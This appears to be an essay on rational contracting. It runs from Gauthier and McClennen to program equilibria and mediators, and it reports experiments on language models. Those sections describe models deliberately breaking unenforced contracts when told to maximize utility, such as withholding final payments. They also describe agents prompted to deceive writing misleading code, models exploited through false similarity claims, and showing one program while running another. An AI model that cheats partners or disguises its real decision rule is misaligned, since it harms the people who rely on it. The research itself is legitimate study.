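In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen connects Gauthier's agent, which chooses a disposition, with his own, which chooses a plan. A resolute agent compares whole plans, adopts the best one, and carries it out even if a different act would serve it better at some later step. Its reason for each act in the plan is that the plan was best.

An appendix to *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* proves that a resolute agent will keep a contract under certain conditions. In the cap trade where Rose moves first, Bill gets only 1 if he chooses case by case, because she foresees that he would break his promise. If he is resolute and she can see his plan, he gets 2 by planning to keep the promise. Once he has her cap, he could get 3 by breaking the promise, but no plan that Rose can see in advance will get him that much.

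The proof assumes that both parties prefer the completed deal to no deal, that a victim of cheating would have done better without the deal, and that the first mover can see the other's plan. The result depends mainly on the last assumption. Suppose that Rose always recognises an honest plan but detects a dishonest one only with probability d. A plan to cheat then earns Bill 3 − 2d on average, so honesty is the better plan only if d exceeds 1/2. If the reward for cheating is 10, d must exceed 8/9. The continuation probability had to reach the same thresholds under grim trigger. In both settings Bill loses a chance at mutual cooperation by cheating, because Rose refuses to trade with him either now or later.

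An agent that keeps every contract whatever its partner does is open to exploitation. The appendix therefore includes a second theorem in which both parties can cheat. The best plan is then to comply if the partner complies and defect if the partner defects. Defecting against a partner who has defected is usually in the agent's immediate interest. Complying with a partner who has already complied is not, so only this part of the plan requires resolve. An agent that decided case by case would defect instead.

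The theorems do not cover every breach. Resolute choice can rule out breaches that would have made a deal not worth signing, but it leaves room for smaller ones. In one of the paper's catering contracts, the customer owes $180 over 11 weeks, with the last $6 due after the final delivery. A caterer who expected to earn more than $6 from the contract would accept it even if the customer openly planned to withhold that payment. The customer's best plan is then to comply until the last week and keep the $6, because the caterer has nothing left to withhold. The caterer could refuse such customers on principle, but turning down a profitable deal would itself require resolve.

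### Why keep the rule when the moment comes?

The main objection is that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are not rational. MacIntosh develops it for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second. Gauthier holds that a rational choice is the one that best satisfies the agent's present preferences, and he uses this standard to justify adopting the constrained disposition. But the standard still applies after Rose, who moves first, has handed over her cap. Bill's disposition has by then secured her cooperation, so he would do better to drop it and become a straightforward maximizer.

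MacIntosh considers the reply that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. But once Rose has moved, the rational disposition for Bill to have is the straightforward one, so by this standard it is rational for him to break his promise and keep both caps.

Bill could avoid this by making the disposition permanent. He has good reason to, since Rose has no guarantee if he can abandon it when it suits him. MacIntosh accepts that wanting a permanent disposition may be rational, but denies that this makes the later acts rational. In his words, Bill "has rationally causally configured" himself to behave irrationally. Derek Parfit gives a similar example in the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats will have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug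 even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

Gaus makes the related complaint that a theory changes what "rational" means if it solves the compliance problem by giving up case-by-case choice. Moehler largely accepts this, but he still thinks that instrumental morality can solve the problem under certain conditions without such a change.

Gauthier answers that the ordinary standard is mistaken. Darwall (2022) explains that Gauthier considers constrained maximization the correct theory of rational conduct, and not just a theory people would benefit from believing, because people who accept it and act on it can make agreements that others cannot. This will not persuade someone who already judges acts one at a time, since it seems that a theory can be beneficial to accept without being true. In Parfit's example, a robber makes it profitable to believe that ignoring threats is always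 rational, but this hardly makes the belief true.

Another objection is that rational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction in terms. If payoffs recorded what a player would choose in the game, a player who cooperated could not really have had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden's *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* avoids this problem by defining payoffs through the choices a person would make alone. Bill's payoffs then show that he would rather have two caps than one if only he were choosing, but not what he should do when Rose is choosing too. This makes Gauthier's view coherent, though it doesn't show that the view is right.

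Sugden also suggests that a constrained maximizer might use team reasoning, in which each person asks "What should we do?" and then plays their part in the answer. For example, two footballers on the same team have to coordinate a pass without speaking. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11 per cent, and if they go different ways it is zero. They should obviously both go right, but a player who asks what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, finds only that right is best if his teammate goes right. The teammate is in the same position. If both ask what they should do as a team, the answer is to go right, and each can do his part. Sugden reads constrained maximization as a version of team reasoning grounded in agreement and mutual benefit.

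The comparison helps to explain how agents might settle on a joint plan, but it is less helpful in explaining why an agent would keep the promise. A footballer who expects his teammate to go right has good reason to go right too, because that gives him the best chance of the goal he wants. But when Bill expects Rose to cooperate, he can get more of what he wants by defecting. Team reasoning requires him to disregard this, and an agent that cares only about its own goals would still need a reason to do so.

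MacIntosh prefers to solve the problem by changing what the agent wants. Suppose Bill comes to value cooperating with like-minded people for its own sake, and that this is worth 1.5 to him. Keeping his promise to Rose is now worth 3.5 and breaking it 3. He cooperates freely, and doing so is rational by the ordinary standard. If Rose has the same preference, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The drawback for Gauthier's theory is that Bill no longer constrains himself, because he is doing what he most wants. His original goals gave him a reason to acquire the new preference, but he hands over the cap because of the new preference itself.

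### Seeming constrained

Bill might do even better by looking like a constrained maximizer without being one. He would then get the trades that trustworthy people get and also keep both caps. Hobbes said an alliance would admit such a man only by mistake, and q measures how often people make that mistake.

If impostors were undetectable, constrained maximizers would trust them as often as they trusted each other. The ratio p/q would then be 1, but it must exceed 2 even when almost everyone is constrained, so honesty would never be the better strategy. If almost everyone were a constrained maximizer and they recognised each other 90 per cent of the time, they would have to detect more than 55 per cent of impostors for honesty to be the better strategy. Gauthier's argument therefore requires dispositions to be fairly visible, though not completely transparent.

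One reply is that constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at spotting cheats, since they gain from every improvement. But impostors also gain from every improvement in their disguise, and we can't tell from the theory which side will stay ahead. Another reply is that people find it hard to hide their real attitudes. Gauthier expects societies to bring up their members to feel guilty when they behave like straightforward maximizers, and guilt might well give an impostor away. But he says his argument does not depend on such feelings, which is important here because agents without moral motivation would have no guilt to reveal.

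A record of good conduct isn't enough to show that an agent has bound itself to a rule, because a straightforward maximizer with many rounds ahead of it also keeps its agreements. To tell the two apart, a partner would need evidence of how the agent acted when cheating would have benefited it and it had no reason to expect consequences, or some way to inspect how the agent decides.

### Dispositions set by design or training

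People cannot easily give themselves a disposition that survives temptation, but a developer can give one to an artificial agent. The developer can write a program that cooperates with programs like itself, as the philosopher Peter Danielson did, or train a model to keep its agreements. MacIntosh's examples of permanent mechanisms include "hard-wired psychological traits", a description that is nearly literal for a simple program.

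This makes the main objection much less important in practice. If Bill's agent will hand over its cap, it makes no difference to Rose that a philosopher might call the act irrational. Gaus similarly says that people who are purely instrumental cannot reason themselves into following rules, but that evolution can produce people who follow them. Training could do the same for artificial agents, and a developer needs only ordinary instrumental reasons to choose a constrained agent over a straightforward one.

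The objection still applies if anybody can change the agent after others have come to trust it. Once Rose's agent has delivered, Bill might gain by replacing his own agent or giving it new instructions, so he faces a temptation to defect that his agent does not. The agent's fixed disposition reassures Rose only if Bill cannot change it in time or has a reason not to, such as a reputation to protect.

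A trained model is also less fixed than a short program, because it can reason about its situation and a user can tell it to pursue profit. Its habit of keeping agreements has to persist despite both. Training can also go wrong if trainers reward an agent for keeping agreements in cases they can observe. A straightforward maximizer that keeps only the agreements somebody checks then gets the same reward as an agent that keeps every agreement.

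Training might instead give the model a lasting preference for keeping its word, as in MacIntosh's solution. The model would then keep its word whenever that preference was strong enough. But because its developer would have given it a goal about keeping rules, it would no longer be an example of what agents can achieve without one. The developer would have done the instrumental reasoning earlier, when deciding what kind of agent to build.

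Artificial agents may be better able to make their plans visible. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* suggests in its appendix that one AI agent could learn another's plan by simulating that agent, or infer the plan from past conduct. If either method worked reliably, p would be close to 1 and q close to 0, so both Gauthier's condition and the resolute agent's would be easy to meet.

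### Language models with a contract to keep

The main experiments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* test how language models behave after signing a contract that nobody enforces, when they are instructed to maximize their own utility. In the test environment, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer carry out a catering contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of the weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the five weeks in between. In most versions, ingredient prices vary, some stock spoils and some orders arrive incomplete, and only the caterer can see this. The two cannot communicate or renegotiate after signing. The only sanction for violating the contract is that the other party may stop performing it.

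As opponents and standards of comparison, the researchers used the three kinds of agent mentioned earlier, each written as a program:

- The rational complier aims to satisfy the contract with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever its partner does.
- The rational exploiter pays nothing as a customer and cooks nothing as a caterer.
- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until its partner violates it, and then stops performing for good.

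The conditional complier is much like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, but it reacts to what its partner has done instead of trying to judge its partner beforehand.

In the programs' results, breaking the contract sometimes earns an agent more than keeping it. A caterer that keeps the contract with a conditional complier earns 49.0 on average. If it cooks nothing, it earns 145.4 from a customer who pays regardless, but only 56.3 from a conditional complier, who stops paying after the first missed delivery. That is slightly more than it earns by keeping the contract, but the difference is too small to be certain. A customer who never pays a conditional complier ends with 200.0, compared with 343.8 for keeping the contract. Customers gain more by paying for most of the contract and stopping near the end.

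The researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves to study how agents keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them. They ran 4,860 games, pairing three language models with the three programs in both roles, and the programs with one another. The table gives the results against conditional compliers, which never cheat first on purpose. "Defected first" means the agent violated the contract before its partner did.

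| Agent | Defected first as customer | Payoff as customer | Defected first as caterer | Payoff as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347.1 | 42% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 355.8 | 16% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366.1 | 29% | 54.7 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 343.8 | 3% | 49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. It met its obligations in 83 per cent of payment weeks, about the rate expected from missing one payment in six. Withholding the last payment raised its payoff 22.3, or about 6 per cent, above the conditional complier's. In a very clear example of case-by-case choice, a Claude Opus 5 caterer in one game delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then stopped deliberately, having calculated that it would lose less by giving up those payments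 than by continuing.

Most of the customers' breaches were deliberate. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each agent's reasoning at its first breach and classified the cause. It judged 93.6 per cent of customer defections deliberate, averaged over the three models, and the rest misreadings of the contract. Among caterers, who have the harder job, the share was 55.6 per cent, with Opus 5 at 89.3 per cent and Gemini at 27.6 per cent. Most of Gemini's failures came from bad planning. These shares are approximate because the classifier made only one pass and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 customer defections had no usable reasoning to classify. In the environments with random shocks, the models defected first about as often when a competent caterer could fulfil the contract 95 per cent of the time as when it could do so only 55 per cent, so difficulty doesn't explain the defections.

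The models were much better at protecting themselves. Against exploiters, they stopped performing at some point in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games where they had the chance, although Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 as a caterer before it stopped. The models thus followed the part of a conditional rule that serves an agent's immediate interest, but often failed to follow the part that requires resolve.

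The experiment shows how these models behave by default when told to maximize utility, but it leaves open whether they are capable of resolve. Each game began with a contract already in force, so the model had not negotiated it, and its partner had no chance to inspect the model's plan and refuse to sign. Gauthier and McClennen both rely on that chance to make honesty advantageous. Without it, a purely instrumental agent has little reason to make the last payment. A test of self-binding would have to let partners learn a model's plan before deciding whether to deal with it.

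A further obstacle is that agents sometimes agree to contracts that don't benefit both sides. In the negotiation experiments, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1 per cent of the resulting contracts were not good for both sides. Even a resolute agent has no instrumental reason to plan to keep a contract it expects to lose from. The problem was worst where prices and deliveries were most uncertain. In one such environment, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both parties on average.

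Two small changes to the instructions greatly reduced defection, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The researchers told some models to avoid violating the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that nothing would force them to. They told others that the game was repeated and that a violation might lose them future contracts with the same partner. Telling models only to plan ahead under uncertainty made no significant difference.

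The two instructions probably work for different reasons. The prospect of future contracts gives an instrumental agent a motive to comply, and even a small chance of one should be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, gained 22.3 on average by cheating once. If cheating also ends all further contracts with the caterer, complying is the better choice as long as the chance of another contract is at least about 13 per cent. The prohibition offers no such gain, so a model that obeys it is following its instructions, and the restraint comes from whoever wrote them.

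The models also earned less when they complied. Customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage had come from cheating. Gemini stayed above that level as a customer, but only because it continued to defect. Caterers' payoffs fell well below the program's. A user who cares only about profit in a single contract would therefore have a reason to omit the prohibition.

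The models' willingness to defect also varied with the story around the contract. Two other versions of the catering game, one about hotel cleaning and one about AI hosting, had the same structure but used sums of money 100 and 1,000 times as large. In the most uncertain environment, averaged over both roles and all three opponents, Claude Opus 5 defected first in 32 per cent of catering games, 44 per cent of cleaning games and 57 per cent of hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58 per cent in catering to 70 per cent in hosting, while Gemini's hardly changed. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which act is best, so either the wording or the larger figures must have influenced the models. A partner that had watched Opus 5 keep its catering contracts would have overestimated its reliability in a hosting contract.

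## Rules that other agents can read

Gauthier's constrained maximizer has to judge its partner's disposition from imperfect signs, and his argument fails if the maximizer misjudges too often. Programs may do better, because a program's decision rule is a text that another program can read before either acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. If Rose's program can read Bill's, it can respond to what Bill's program will do, even if the two meet only once and nobody else hears about it.

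### Danielson's cooperators

Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, built agents of this kind and ran tournaments between them. He wrote them in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so that each could recognise its opponent's strategy. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that Danielson excluded repeated games because he regarded strategies such as tit for tat as mechanisms of selfishness. In Danielson's view, an agent shows that it is moral only by cooperating in a single encounter from which it expects no later gain.

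Four of the agents matter here:

- The unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- The unconditional defector always defects.
- The conditional cooperator cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. It is Gauthier's constrained maximizer in the form of a program.
- The reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's own proposal, cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection.

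The table shows what each agent earns in the cap game. The average assumes that all four kinds of partner are equally common.

| Payoff to | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
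| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better because it defects against the unconditional cooperator. It reads its partner's rule and finds that the partner will cooperate whatever happens. Cooperating would only lower its own payoff by 1, so it defects and gets 3. The conditional cooperator checks only whether its partner will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 2. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains.

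The table leaves out a difficulty that arises when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each one's move depends on how the other would respond, so neither can go first. Other pairs of rules contradict each other, such as "do what the other does" and "do the opposite of what the other does". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programs with such rules may run in endless loops and never move. Danielson wrote approximations of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators that cooperate with their own copies. Philipps suggests a general default by which two players with the same rule cooperate whenever the rule leaves their choice open.

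### Is the reciprocal cooperator moral?

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson addressed this charge in a chapter called "A Moral Monster?". Philipps reports that he answered it with the evolutionary argument that conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, who in turn provide defectors with victims.

In a population without defectors, conditional and unconditional cooperators all earn 2, so nothing prevents the unconditional ones from becoming more common by chance. If some defectors then arrive, each earns 1 more than a conditional cooperator does from each unconditional cooperator it meets, and 1 less from each conditional one. Defectors therefore spread as soon as unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. A reciprocal cooperator earns as much as a defector from unconditional cooperators and from defectors, and 1 more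 from other reciprocal cooperators, so it out-earns defectors however many unconditional cooperators there are.

Philipps objects that, applied to human society, this argument would justify getting rid of careless people so that profiteers have nobody to cheat, much as a farmer might kill the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks a state that followed such a policy would no longer be a moral entity. He also doubts that exploiting trusting partners is always more rational. Bargaining takes time, and he cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores prospered because customers could rely on their fixed prices.

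The evolutionary argument shows that the reciprocal cooperator's rule is effective, not that it is moral. The reciprocal cooperator gives no weight to the unconditional cooperator's loss, and it cooperates with other agents only because its cooperation secures theirs. It is therefore under no moral constraint, but it is a very good instrumental agent when others can read its rule.

### Program equilibrium

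An encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality* notes that Danielson expected ethics to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, which is impossible according to game theory. His agents' cooperation is consistent with game theory, because reading each other's rules changes the game into one where players choose programs that determine their moves.

Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this larger game in 2004. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and both then act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

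The simplest example of cooperation uses a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's CliqueBot defects and he gets at most 1. Rose is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch programs. Their cooperation doesn't depend on future dealings, and neither has to resist a temptation to defect after the other has acted.

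As with repeated play, cooperation is only one of many possible results. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a folk theorem for program games. Under this theorem, programs that meet only once can sustain the kinds of outcome that otherwise require repetition. These include lopsided outcomes, like the earlier arrangement that gave Bill more than Rose.

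CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy. A comment is a note for human readers and doesn't affect what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both copies defect. Two firms that independently wrote equivalent programs would have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved partners, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs deserved to be on it.

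A more flexible program might run its opponent's code to see what it will do. If both programs do this, Bill's simulates Rose's, which simulates Bill's, and so on without end. *Math for AI safety* suggests giving each program a small probability of acting without simulating. Suppose that probability is 5 per cent, and the program cooperates when it doesn't simulate. A chain of simulations then lasts 20 levels on average and ends in cooperation, which every level above copies. Against a program that always defects, the program loses only 0.05 per meeting on average.

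### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

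It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because it finds no such proof.

The difficult case is FairBot against FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation is consistent with this rule, but so, it seems, is mutual defection, with neither finding a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the question. If a set of axioms can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then the axioms can prove the statement itself. A consistent system of this kind can therefore prove that its own proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove, even though one expects whatever is provable to be true.

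The argument for the two FairBots then runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose that P had a proof. Each FairBot could then prove that the other cooperates, and by its own rule it would cooperate. P would therefore be true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to carry out step 2, so they prove that P is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P. Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

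The reasoning depends only on what the programs do, so it still works when different people write FairBots in different programming languages or change the comments in the code.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If they had a proof that both would defect, each would defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out the outcomes when eight programs, including one of this type called CupodBot, play against one another.

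A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots with the same limit cooperate once the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### PrudentBot and the trusting partner

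FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and construct PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

| Opponent | Provably cooperates with PrudentBot | Provably defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's payoff |
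|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defects | 3 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defects | 1 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates | 2 |

The proofs of cooperation in the last two rows use the same circular argument as before. The proofs about DefectBot also need the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore uses a slightly stronger system for this check, with the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an added axiom.

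PrudentBot gets the same payoffs as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, with FairBot in place of the conditional cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator checks how its partner would respond to defection, while PrudentBot checks how its partner treats another program. Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs of this general type, one that ignores third parties cannot both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

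Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot on the grounds that many things in the world behave like it without being owed anything. Their example is deliberately silly. Someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into a form that would put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the patient is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting friends.

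This is a good reason not to cooperate with everything that happens to benefit an agent, but it is a weaker defence when the trusting program belongs to a person who bears the loss. The virus example works because the virus's interests don't matter, and PrudentBot does not check whether its opponent's do. GPT-4o mini cooperated in the repeated games described earlier however short the future was. A purely instrumental agent would therefore treat it like the virus, even though GPT-4o mini often acts on behalf of people.

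No program, including PrudentBot, could be the best in every setting, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Agents that can read a program's code can reward or punish any feature of it, including features unrelated to cooperation.

### Similarity without source code

Agents can base cooperation on much less than each other's full program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a rule that receives only a noisy measure of how much the two submitted rules differ. A simple rule is to cooperate when the reported difference is within a set threshold. If Bill's threshold is 1/2 and Rose's is 3/4, the reported difference is 1/4 plus noise. In the paper's example, both players choosing a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium in which they always cooperate.

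Bill could defect more often by lowering his threshold. But this would increase the difference between the rules, so Rose's rule would make her defect more often too. In the cap game, he gains 0.01 for each percentage point his own chance of cooperating falls, and loses 0.02 for each point hers falls. He therefore has no reason to lower his threshold if her chance of cooperating falls at least half as fast as his.

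Another argument connects similarity with cooperation. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning superrationality. If Bill and Rose are equally rational and in the same situation, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, and they do better if both cooperate.

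Suppose Bill thinks that Rose will make the same choice as he does with probability s. Under evidential decision theory, he treats his own choice as evidence of hers. He then expects 2s from cooperating and 3 − 2s from defecting, so he cooperates when s is above 3/4. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of his choice. Because his choice doesn't affect Rose's, he gains 1 by defecting whatever she does, even if she is his exact replica. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Both are accounts of what best serves an agent's goals, so an agent could follow either and still be instrumental.

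Similarity-based cooperation does not depend on this dispute. When Bill changes the rule he submits, the reported difference changes, and Rose's rule responds to it. Because Bill causes this response, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit a cooperative rule.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to similarity alone. Nine models were given a single prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for the other player's similarity to them. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100.

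The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was instrumental. Maximizing the model's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of responses. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning by assuming that when one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps its strategy. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects a payoff of 2b instead of 1, so switching is better when b is above 1/2.

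The weakness is that the models accept poor evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers on standard tests. With a payoff of 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, the models' average payoff was 1.73 when the scores came from moral dilemmas and 1.02 when they came from a very hard exam, on which their answers often differed. When the models instead judged similarity themselves by reading each other's exam answers and reasoning, they found each other much more alike than their answers were, and the average rose to 1.62. An agent could exploit such models just by convincing them that it resembles them.

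### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can also read programs directly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It was still right 84.2 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

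If the errors were equally common in both directions, 84 per cent accuracy would satisfy Gauthier's recognition condition as long as at least about a quarter of the population was constrained. But the test is narrower than the judgment a trading partner has to make, since a program that cheats only in round 11 would pass it and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would fail.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs and play them against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

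Cooperative agents, deceptive agents and pure payoff maximizers all generally earned most against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often but did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also calculated which types would spread if higher earners multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because rules like tit for tat are easy to program, while the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

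The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of play. The agents kept adapting to what they had read between matches, but the cooperation looks more like ordinary reciprocity than like the program equilibria of CliqueBot or FairBot. The experiment used only one model, with ten runs for each pairing. It leaves open whether language models would write programs that cooperate in a single encounter because of what they read in the opponent's code.

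### What inspection can miss, and what it costs

Most current agents have no short program that other agents could read. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network's policy consists of a huge number of parameters, with no structure that another agent can readily interpret. If an agent's code passes each decision to a language model, reading the code reveals little about what the agent will do. Lin and colleagues propose that agents act through readable programs and use language models to interpret those programs approximately. They tested this in coordination games and a foraging task, where agents have little to gain by cheating.

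Ordinary code can be unreadable too. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can determine how every program will behave. FairBot stays safe by defecting whenever it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate, but it then also defects against honest partners whose code is too complicated for it to find one.

The code an agent shows must also be the code it runs. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most obviously artificial part of their setup. Bill could show Rose CliqueBot and run DefectBot. As with the resolute agent's plans, he then benefits from honesty only if she catches at least half of such attempts. Code that an agent really runs can also mislead. The deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment sometimes wrote programs that seemed mainly meant to give a false impression.

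Even if Bill shows Rose the code his agent really runs, she can't rely on it if he can replace it afterward, just as she can't rely on a trained disposition if he can retrain the agent. For a swap that takes a second, Bill could lock his program until the trade is complete. For an 11-week catering contract, he would have to give up the ability to update his agent for 11 weeks, even to correct faults.

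Finally, inspection takes time and computing power, so agents may have reason to skip it. Suppose that reading a partner's program lowers an agent's payoff by c. Two conditional cooperators then earn 2 − c each. An unconditional cooperator among them earns 2 because it reads nothing, so unconditional cooperators spread until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Among reciprocal cooperators, a program that trusts everyone earns 0 and one that always defects earns 1. A program that inspects does better than either as long as c is less than 1. The reciprocal cooperators' exploitation of unconditional cooperators, which Gauthier found monstrous, therefore gives agents a reason to keep reading one another's rules.

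## Mediators and enforceable contracts

Reading a partner's program doesn't help much if the program is a huge neural network, or if its owner can replace it after it has been read. Agents can avoid both problems by relying on a third party whose rule is short and public. Rose then needs to know only what the third party will do, not how Bill decides. The third party may be a mediator, which acts on the agents' behalf, or it may enforce payments that the agents have agreed to in a contract.

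### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that agents may allow to choose their actions according to a publicly known rule. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) require a mediator to follow its announced rule reliably but give it no power to compel anyone. An agent that rejects the rule can still choose its own action.

Suppose Bill and Rose meet once and can each delegate their decision to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf.

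| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) | Rose cooperates | Rose defects | Rose delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Rose plays for herself, Bill gets the same by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for him. If she delegates, he gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, and it is always better than cooperating, which makes it weakly dominant. Once both have delegated, neither has a move left, so Bill never has to resist the temptation to defect.

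Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since Bill gains nothing by delegating alone. But he loses nothing either, and if there is any chance x that Rose will delegate, he earns x more on average by delegating than by defecting. If the mediator charged a fee f for each use, however, delegating would be worthwhile only if x exceeded f.

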